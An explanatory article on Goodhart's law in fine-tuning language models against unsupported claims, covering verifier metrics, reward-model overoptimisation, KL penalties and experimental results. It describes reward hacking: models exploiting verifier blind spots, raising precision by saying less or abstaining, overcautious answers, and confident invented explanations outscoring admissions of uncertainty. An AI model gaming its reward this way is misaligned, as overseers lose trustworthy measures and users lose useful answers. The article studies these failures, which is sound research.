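# Goodhart's law in fine-tuning language models against unsupported claims

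## Goodhart's law and the measurement of unsupported claims

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. The best-known wording of the law came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

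The law bears on a practical problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one small piece after another. They write fluently but often state things that nothing backs up. These statements are usually called hallucinations, but a more exact term is unsupported claims, meaning statements that the evidence consulted does not back, whether or not they are true. Developers try to reduce such claims by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. They want a model that people can rely on and learn from, but they can only compute a proxy, a count or rate of unsupported claims. Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a neural network means optimising a chosen measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

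A model's score for unsupported claims can improve because the model has learned more, but also because it says less, gives safe generalities instead of answering the question, or replies "I don't know".

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms. In their basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a quantity G but cannot act on it directly, and so keeps only options whose measured score M reaches a threshold. In the invented examples that follow, M is precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims for which a verifier (the program or model that checks them) finds support.

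Random error in a measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, options with a high M tend to have both a high G and an error that raises their score. Suppose a team fine-tunes fifty versions of a model, scores each with an imperfect verifier and releases the one with the highest measured precision. The versions average 70%, and the winner scores 80%. If true precision and the verifier's error vary equally widely across versions, and both follow a normal distribution, then on average half of the winner's lead is due to error, and the best estimate of its true precision is 75%. The winner is still a sensible choice, but its true precision is likely to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

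Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high values of a measure leads to cases where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary biographies of ten to forty claims, those with higher precision may well be better. But the easiest way to reach 100% precision is to write very little. "Mary I was a queen of England" is accurate but useless as a biography. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find this variant especially worrying because mild optimisation may give no sign that the relationship will break down.

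In the third variant, causal Goodhart, someone tries to achieve a goal by changing a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A writer who knows a subject makes few unsupported claims about it, so a low count is a fair sign of knowledge. But the knowledge causes the low count, so training a model to leave out dates, figures and names lowers the count without changing what the model knows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are long, and a reward that picks up on length then yields longer answers that are no better.

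Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. A common example, possibly a legend, is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Similarly, if a hospital buys whichever chatbot has the lowest rate of unsupported claims, a vendor could find out which verifier the hospital uses and train the chatbot to exploit that verifier's blind spots. The vendor could then win the contract without making the chatbot more reliable. Training can also produce a chatbot that exploits these blind spots without the vendor intending it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward through behaviour that does not serve the goal. Whether it counts as adversarial or extremal Goodhart depends partly on whether one treats the model as an agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the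 models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies, but says it is plausible that later systems will be capable of them.

These mechanisms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that they appear as optimisation increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a proxy that worked under light tuning may still fail under heavier training.

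### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes good claims with bad ones, and a single verdict on the whole of it throws most of the information away. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *FActScore* by cutting answers into what they call atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. A sentence to the effect that Mary I ruled England and Ireland from July 1553 until her death holds at least four of them. Checkers compare each atomic fact with a chosen source of knowledge. The score of an answer is its precision:

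precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, excluding those on which it abstains.

They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and hired freelancers to check the facts against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had a precision of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Precision was lower for obscure people; ChatGPT's fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. Precision was also markedly lower for facts that came late in an answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train on it, because a model can raise its score by stopping early.

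Human checking, at $4 a biography, is far too expensive for training, which may require many thousands of scored answers. So Min and colleagues built an automatic version. One language model splits the answer into facts, a search step fetches passages from the source, and another model judges each fact against those passages. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. But the overall score can be accurate even when some individual judgments are wrong. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were unsupported facts that it marked as supported.

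Min and colleagues noted that a model may score higher on precision by abstaining often or stating few facts, so they recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score. In their comparison of a dozen models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same precision, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined to answer less often (12% of the time against 16%). They also included a short biography of Mary I that has high precision but doesn't mention how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

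Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tried to repair this in *VERISCORE*. Their method extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It then runs each claim as a Google query, collects up to ten results, and has a model decide whether the results support the claim. The larger change is in the scoring. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and K the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt, then

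P = S ÷ (all claims in the answer)
R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1
F = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If K = 30, a hypothetical answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has P = 0.75, R = 0.5 and F = 0.60. A second answer with 5 claims, all supported, has P = 1, R = 0.17 and F = 0.29. The second answer has higher precision but a much lower F. However, Song and colleagues concede that their measure favours longer outputs and penalises a brief answer to a question that calls for one. The formula also does not account for relevance, so padding an answer with safe facts will raise F.

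This kind of checking is still current practice. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure, and sets K from the number of supported claims instead of all claims. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a single trained system that groups related claims, searches when its confidence is low and stores evidence for reuse. It also reports a false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that the verifier wrongly labels supported. This rate may be the most important thing to know about a verifier used in training, because optimisation can find and exploit errors in the model's favour. Some of the errors it is likely to exploit are already known. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its checker tended to approve statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them,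 and that it sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence.

### Supported claims and true claims

A verifier can check a claim only against evidence, so Min and colleagues define their score by whether a given source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

One biography in their study credited the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with various awards for a first-time director for the film *Kick*. Wikipedia contains a nearly identical sentence, but it is wrong. A table in Wikipedia correctly lists one such award, and the news article cited for the sentence does not support it. A verifier that retrieved the sentence would have labelled a false claim as supported.

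The reverse happened with a claim that Zamfir Arbore belonged to the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. The newspaper's Wikipedia page mentions this, but annotators marked the claim as not supported, apparently because Arbore's own page does not.

Obscure but possibly true claims make up a large part of what verifiers reject. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 176 of the claims (55%) and contradicted 9 (2.8%). The other 135 were inconclusive, usually because some part of the claim, or the connection between its parts, appeared nowhere in the results. Some were too general to check, such as a claim that a journal had published a systematic review on sex differences in the reinforcing effects of nicotine in 2019, which did not identify the review. Song and colleagues count inconclusive claims as unsupported when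 scoring, so the evidence contradicted only one in sixteen of the 144 claims in that category. Some of the others were surely invented and some were surely true, but the search snippets were not enough to tell which. A model trained on such labels learns to avoid claims that are hard to look up, and how far these overlap with false claims will vary with the subject.

### How training uses the score

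The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and answers they approve of, then adjust the model to make each successive token of those answers more probable. To reduce unsupported claims, they might keep only answers that pass a check. The model learns to imitate these answers but gets no bad ones to learn from. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists negative feedback among the things that preference-based methods add.

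Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is the standard way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The pairs need not come from people. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew ten short biographies of each person from a model, scored them with FActScore and preferred the higher-scoring biography in each of the 45 possible pairs, excluding ties. Since the score is the share of claims that are supported, a biography with five supported claims out of five would beat one with eighteen out of twenty.

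In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for each. Many recent projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). As *DeepDiver* (2025) summarises it, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Training makes answers above the baseline more probable and answers below it less probable. Suppose the reward is precision and four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the answers differ from the baseline by +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1 (common versions also divide by the spread of the group). An answer only has to score above its group's average to be reinforced, so if the first one did so by saying the least, this round of training reinforces saying less.

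Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Tian and colleagues write the usual objective as the average of

r − β × log(p ÷ p₀)

where r is the reward of an answer, p its probability under the model in training, p₀ its probability under the starting model, and β the weight of the charge. If training has made an answer four times as probable as it was at the start, and β is 0.1, the charge comes to about 0.14 (with natural logarithms). That is substantial when the reward is a share between 0 and 1. DPO contains the same β in its formula, and *DeepSeekMath* adds the penalty to the training loss instead of deducting it from the reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour, good and bad. The charge depends only on how far the probabilities move, so a shift towards better answers costs as much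 as an equal shift towards emptier ones, and with a weak penalty the proxy may go on rising after the goal has begun to fall.

### Three models with one error rate

The problem is easiest to see with short factual questions, because the model can either answer or decline to answer. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its developers fine-tune it in three different ways, each of which reduces the number of wrong answers to 10.

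Model A has learned more and now gets 90 questions right. Model B has learned no new answers, but it now abstains on 30 of the 40 questions it used to get wrong. Model C abstains on three questions out of four, whether or not it would have been right, which leaves 15 right answers and 10 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Coverage | Accuracy | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
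| Starting model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| A: learned more | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| B: abstains where it would have erred | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 70% | 60% | 86% |
| C: abstains on most questions | 15 | 10 | 75 | 10% | 25% | 15% | 60% |

The error rate here is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. Coverage is the share of all questions that it answers, and accuracy is the share that it answers correctly. Accuracy when answering is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly.

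All three models cut the error rate from 40% to 10%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would judge them equally successful. Accuracy distinguishes A, B and C, but B scores the same as the starting model even though it has stopped making most of its mistakes. Accuracy when answering shows that C is no better than the starting model at choosing which questions to answer, but it doesn't penalize declining, so a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%.

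Thomas and Uminsky advise using several measures instead of one, which is easy here because the error rate and coverage determine the other two figures. Accuracy equals coverage minus error rate, and accuracy when answering equals accuracy divided by coverage. A further test is forced-answer accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it may not abstain. On that test A would stay at 90%, while B and C would both return to 60%, provided that training had only made them abstain more and had not damaged their knowledge.

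A is plainly the best of the three models. B is better than the starting model under any scoring that treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer. C is also better than the starting model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one and a half times the credit for a right one.

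## What happens to the true goal when a reward model is optimised too far

A developer who watches only the proxy during training cannot tell when performance on the true goal starts to fall. Finding that point requires measuring the true goal repeatedly during training, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model instead of human judges to avoid this expense.

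Their experiment uses reward models, which are language models adapted to output a score instead of text. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and then use its score as the reward. The OpenAI team treated the score of one reward model, which they called the gold model, as the goal. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

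The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, which leaves the model unchanged. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### The two curves

To compare runs, the team needed a measure of how far optimisation had gone. They used the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, which is the average of log(p ÷ p₀) over the optimised model's answers, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's gold score is 0, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

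best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the weight of a KL penalty.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and falls back to zero at d = 4. At the peak, the sampler is choosing the best of about 150 answers, and at d = 4 it is choosing the best of about 24 million. With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d ≈ 20, where the gold score is about 5, and returns to zero at d ≈ 55.

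Each method has its own fitted constants, so these heights don't show that reinforcement learning is five times better. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence to reach a given improvement, because each training step starts where the last one ended, whereas best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting model. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead of d made the two methods look much more alike.

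The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted new results up to n = 60,000. However, the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. β shrank smoothly with proxy size, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did little better than guessing. Making four passes over the same data was no better than making one, while four times as much data helped substantially. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

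Gao and colleagues relate these constants to three of the four variants of Goodhart's law. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, in which optimisation selects partly for random error, though causal Goodhart would look much the same in their data. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy scores these less reliably. On this reading, larger proxies have a smaller β because they score unfamiliar answers more reliably than smaller ones do.

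The gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgment. Any difference between its scores and what people want is another source of over-optimisation, and the experiment leaves this source out.

### When the goal levels off and when it falls

Random error alone need not make the goal fall. If the error is independent of the goal and both follow a normal distribution, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected goal, so the decline in the gold score must have some other cause. One candidate is the shape of the error distribution, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse with the model

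M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. They keep only the options with the highest M and work out what happens to G as the selection becomes stricter. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law when further selection is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it is harmful.

The outcome depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the chance of a large error falls off exponentially, the average G rises at first and then levels off, after which stricter selection has no effect on it. A power law is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under an exponential or normal distribution. If the error follows a power law, the average G rises and then falls back to its value before any selection.

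Comparing an option with G = 1 to one with G = 0 shows why G drops. At a threshold of 2, the good option needs an error of at least 1 and the bad one an error of at least 2. If the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^−2.5, the good option is 5.7 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, they need errors of at least 99 and 100, and the good option is only 2.5% more likely to pass. Almost every option that passes this higher threshold does so because of a huge error, and huge errors are equally likely for good and bad options. With exponential error, being one point closer to the threshold multiplies the chance of passing by the same factor at every threshold, so G levels off instead of falling.

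A high correlation between measure and goal gives little protection against this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the error is heavy-tailed, selecting a share of options smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation before selection. That share is nearly half of all options at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options.

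These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. If it isn't, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is lower. Selecting for M then drives the expected goal down without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the dependence between goal and error more closely. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the selection threshold rises, even though its correlation with the measure among the selected options goes to zero. They call this the benign case. Dependence only changes how fast the goal rises. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated, the expected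 goal rises by about 0.80 for each point added to the threshold. A covariance of 0.2 reduces this to 0.73, because more of a high score is then error, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94.

In their heavy-tailed example, the goal averages 1 before selection, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the threshold is 100, the expected goal falls to about 1/10,000 when the error's power-law exponent is 3, and to about 1/1,000,000 when it is 4. The second distribution has the lighter tail but lowers the expected goal more, because in this construction a lighter tail ties large errors more tightly to low values of the goal. So a developer would need to know where a proxy's errors occur as well as how large they get.

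When claims are scored by precision, the score lies between 0 and 1, so its error is bounded. This rules out the most extreme effects of over-optimisation, but the error can easily depend on the true goal. For example, if a verifier approves vague claims more readily than specific ones, its errors raise the scores of the least informative answers the most.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

If performance on the true goal rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop optimising before the fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop for small artificial decision problems, such as finding a path across a grid. They paired true rewards with proxies of varying accuracy and increased the optimisation step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its peak.

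Their explanation is geometric. They represent each way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that give how often the model takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction, and training moves the point as far as possible in the direction of the proxy. While the point is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward, provided that the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward, as can happen again at each further turn.

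Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. If a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the maximum possible rate. At θ = 30°, training stops when the gain falls below half that maximum. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline in the true reward.

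The rule often stops training while the true reward is still rising, because it has to allow for the worst true reward compatible with the angle θ. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the problem. The rule also offers no guarantee if the developer underestimates θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a costly but trusted evaluation, such as expert judgment. For a model trained on precision, this might mean having experts rate whole answers for usefulness at several points in training. The developer could also monitor those ratings directly instead of using them to estimate θ.

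A KL penalty is the more common safeguard, and in the OpenAI experiment it worked like early stopping. The penalty made training settle closer to the model's starting point, but at any given distance from that point, it raised the proxy score without measurably changing the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

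Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail altogether if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model writes an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a billion times, and training raises this to once in a thousand and changes nothing else. The average reward rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If scores above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ times, raising their frequency to one in a million adds at least as much reward, with a KL divergence below 0.00003. A model can therefore reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers are the same as before and no better.

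They also prove that if the true goal and the reward model's error are independent and both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises the goal without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the other scored random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards and found none worth exploiting. A model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

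These findings don't explain the fall in OpenAI's gold scores, since light-tailed, independent error should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think that the error was not independent of the goal. They describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of the goal but noisy only for middling answers. Suppose that the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one unit of the average and is zero for all others. An excellent answer scores 6 or more only if it is worth that much, and about one answer in a billion is. About one answer in 800 is a middling one that scores 6 or more through a lucky error. However strictly one selects by score, nearly every answer chosen will be middling. A KL penalty doesn't correct this, because the problem is which answers score highest.

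Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgments as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this in k rounds should raise the gold score by βd log k. With the constants used above and d = 20, four rounds would raise it from about 5 to about 12. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, and it can hold only up to some number of rounds. In later experiments, according to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round gains less than the one before.

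### What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

So far the proxy has been a noisy version of the whole goal, but a count of unsupported claims covers only one of the things people want from an answer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this situation using a model in which people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point one can increase only if another decreases. The proxy rewards some attributes and omits the rest.

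Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The true goal is the sum of all four attributes, but the proxy includes only the first two. Suppose the system starts with 3 units of each attribute in the proxy and 6.4 of each omitted one, for a total of 18.8. Shifting resources towards the proxy helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four stand at 5. Optimising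 the proxy further lowers the total. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 units of each attribute in the proxy, none of the others and a total of 14.1.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true goal below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

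A model trained only to avoid unsupported claims fits the central assumption well on detail. Suppose a model can make ten claims about a person, and its chance of being right falls by five percentage points with each claim, from 95% for the first to 50% for the tenth. Suppose also that a reader gains 1 point from a supported claim and loses 2 from an unsupported one.

| Claims kept | Precision | Supported claims (expected) | Value to the reader |
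|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.5% | 7.25 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 82.5% | 4.95 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.70 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Cutting the four least certain claims makes the answer more useful to the reader. Every further cut raises precision but makes the answer less useful, so usefulness rises and then falls, as the gold score does. Abstention involves the same trade-off.

Other assumptions fit less well. The theorem requires a proxy that can always rise a little if the optimiser gives up more of something else. Precision stops at 100%, and an answer with fifteen supported claims out of fifteen scores the same as one with a single supported claim, so on easy questions optimising for precision creates no pressure to give less detail. The theorem also assumes that the limits on resources are fixed. If training teaches a language model new facts, or lets it search the web, then precision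 and detail can rise together. Some qualities, such as clear grammar, don't compete with precision, so there is no particular reason to expect them to decline.

The theorem also assumes that the optimiser eventually reaches the highest available proxy score, whereas real training stops earlier and often includes a KL penalty. Detail also cannot fall below zero claims, so the worst outcome for this proxy is an answer that tells the reader nothing. The theorem is therefore best used to predict that detail, coverage and relevance are at risk, but not how far a given training run will reduce them.

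Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first holds the omitted attributes constant while the proxy improves, which here might mean comparing only answers with the same number of claims. The second changes the proxy during training so that it always rewards the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the example above, a developer might reward precision until the answers are down to six claims, then add a reward for detail. The second remedy requires changes slow enough for people to keep up with, and an optimiser that reduces an omitted attribute only to improve a rewarded one. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state, but someone must know which attributes are missing.

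### Over-optimisation in recent models

Researchers still find this pattern in newer models, and it can take the form of excessive caution. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list overcautious answers as a kind of reward hacking, alongside redundancy and imitation of style without substance. They trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a mix of prompts, some that test helpfulness and others that test harmlessness.

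Their results also allow an indirect check on KL penalties. Some models were trained against a standard reward model with the penalty, and others without it. GPT-4 compared both kinds to the same model, which the team had trained with a reward model of their own design. The table gives the share of comparisons that the standard models won, with ties counted as half a win.

| | Helpfulness, no penalty | Helpfulness, KL penalty | Harmlessness, no penalty | Harmlessness, KL penalty |
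|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 23% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 25% | 19% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 19% | 20% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 26% | 18% | 54% |

All four models did much better on harmlessness with the penalty. Mistral and Qwen also improved slightly on helpfulness, but both Llama models got worse. A developer who had tested only harmlessness would have concluded that the penalty worked well for all four.

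Miao and colleagues argue that a KL penalty restricts the wrong thing because it penalises every change in wording. In their reward model's internal representations, answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were far from the starting model's answers, while ordinary answers from the trained model were close. They therefore penalised that distance instead. For Llama 2, the resulting model won 28% of helpfulness comparisons against the model trained without any penalty and lost 24%. On harmlessness, it won 39% and lost 16%.

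A better reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. These did better on validation tests than models that score directly, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers optimised against them. Wang and colleagues also explain how optimisation can increase unsupported claims. If an evaluator rewards any final answer that looks logical, a confident invented explanation scores higher than an admission of uncertainty.

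Direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, shows the same rise and fall. According to Wang and colleagues, quality can start to decline before the first pass through the training data is complete, and as the model moves further from its starting point, it may concentrate its probability on a narrow set of safe answers of little use.

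## Rewarding long answers for the share of claims that check out

The first experiments in training models for precision on long answers produced little evidence that the models improved by saying less, but the experiments measured only some of what could go wrong.

### Training on fact-checked preferences

Tian and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, to write short biographies and answer medical questions, using pairs of answers ranked by FActScore. They counted correct and incorrect facts separately, which would show if a model had merely written less. The table gives the average counts per answer before and after DPO.

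| | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.8 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2, medical | 11.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 3.5 |

Errors fell by 29% to 69%, while the number of correct facts held steady or rose. Another version ranked answers by a model's own confidence in each claim, without using Wikipedia. It cut the errors in Llama 1's biographies further, to 2.9, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6.

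Tian and colleagues had used FActScore for both training and evaluation, so they hired people to check some of Llama 1's answers. On biographies, human-rated precision rose by 26 points and FActScore by 25. On medical questions, the human rating rose by 18 points and FActScore by 27, so the human-rated gain was about a third smaller. Regressional Goodhart would produce a gap in this direction, but one comparison isn't enough to show that it did.

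The training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 rated the trained model as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

Tian and colleagues did not test whether their models remained helpful on other kinds of request. Lin, Gao and colleagues did in *FLAME* (2024), using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They applied DPO with pairs chosen for following instructions well, pairs chosen for precision, or both. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model with the one trained only on instruction pairs, so that model's win rate is 50% by definition.

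| Training pairs | Win rate | Precision, biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Change in length of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | |
| Instructions only | 50% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | +22% |
| Facts only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | −5% |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | +14% |

Training for factual accuracy alone removed about three unsupported claims and one supported claim per biography. It made the model more helpful than before, but less helpful than ordinary preference training would have. Ordinary training, however, favoured long answers and so added eight unsupported claims per biography.

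To combine the two kinds of pairs, Lin and colleagues used a model to pick out the prompts that call for facts, and they discarded fact pairs in which one answer followed the instructions much better than the other. When they didn't sort the prompts, precision was two points higher, but the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%. Their full method also changed the supervised fine-tuning before DPO by training the model on its own answers to factual prompts instead of human ones. This gave a precision of 47.9% and a win rate of 51.2%, with more supported claims (25.9) than any other version.

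### Leaving out what the model does not know

Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers because a pilot experiment had shown that more accurate training data could make a model less accurate. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on biographies that a search-assisted model had written with 55% precision, and the resulting model scored 35.7%. A copy fine-tuned on less accurate biographies, written without search, scored 37.9%. They suggest that the more accurate biographies contained facts the model had never learned, and so taught it to state things it didn't know.

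Controlled experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, support this explanation. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, arranging the data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new questions, the model's guesses moved towards B and C as the subjects became less familiar. When a model lacks knowledge, it gives the kind of answer it was trained to give on unfamiliar subjects. It invents detail if those answers were detailed, but writes shorter answers with fewer errors if they left out the unfamiliar parts.

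Writing such training answers by hand is expensive, so for biographies and plot summaries Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Under this reward, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. Precision has no such fixed threshold, because an extra claim raises it only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. Adding a claim with an 85% chance of being true to an answer with 90% precision therefore lowers the expected precision.

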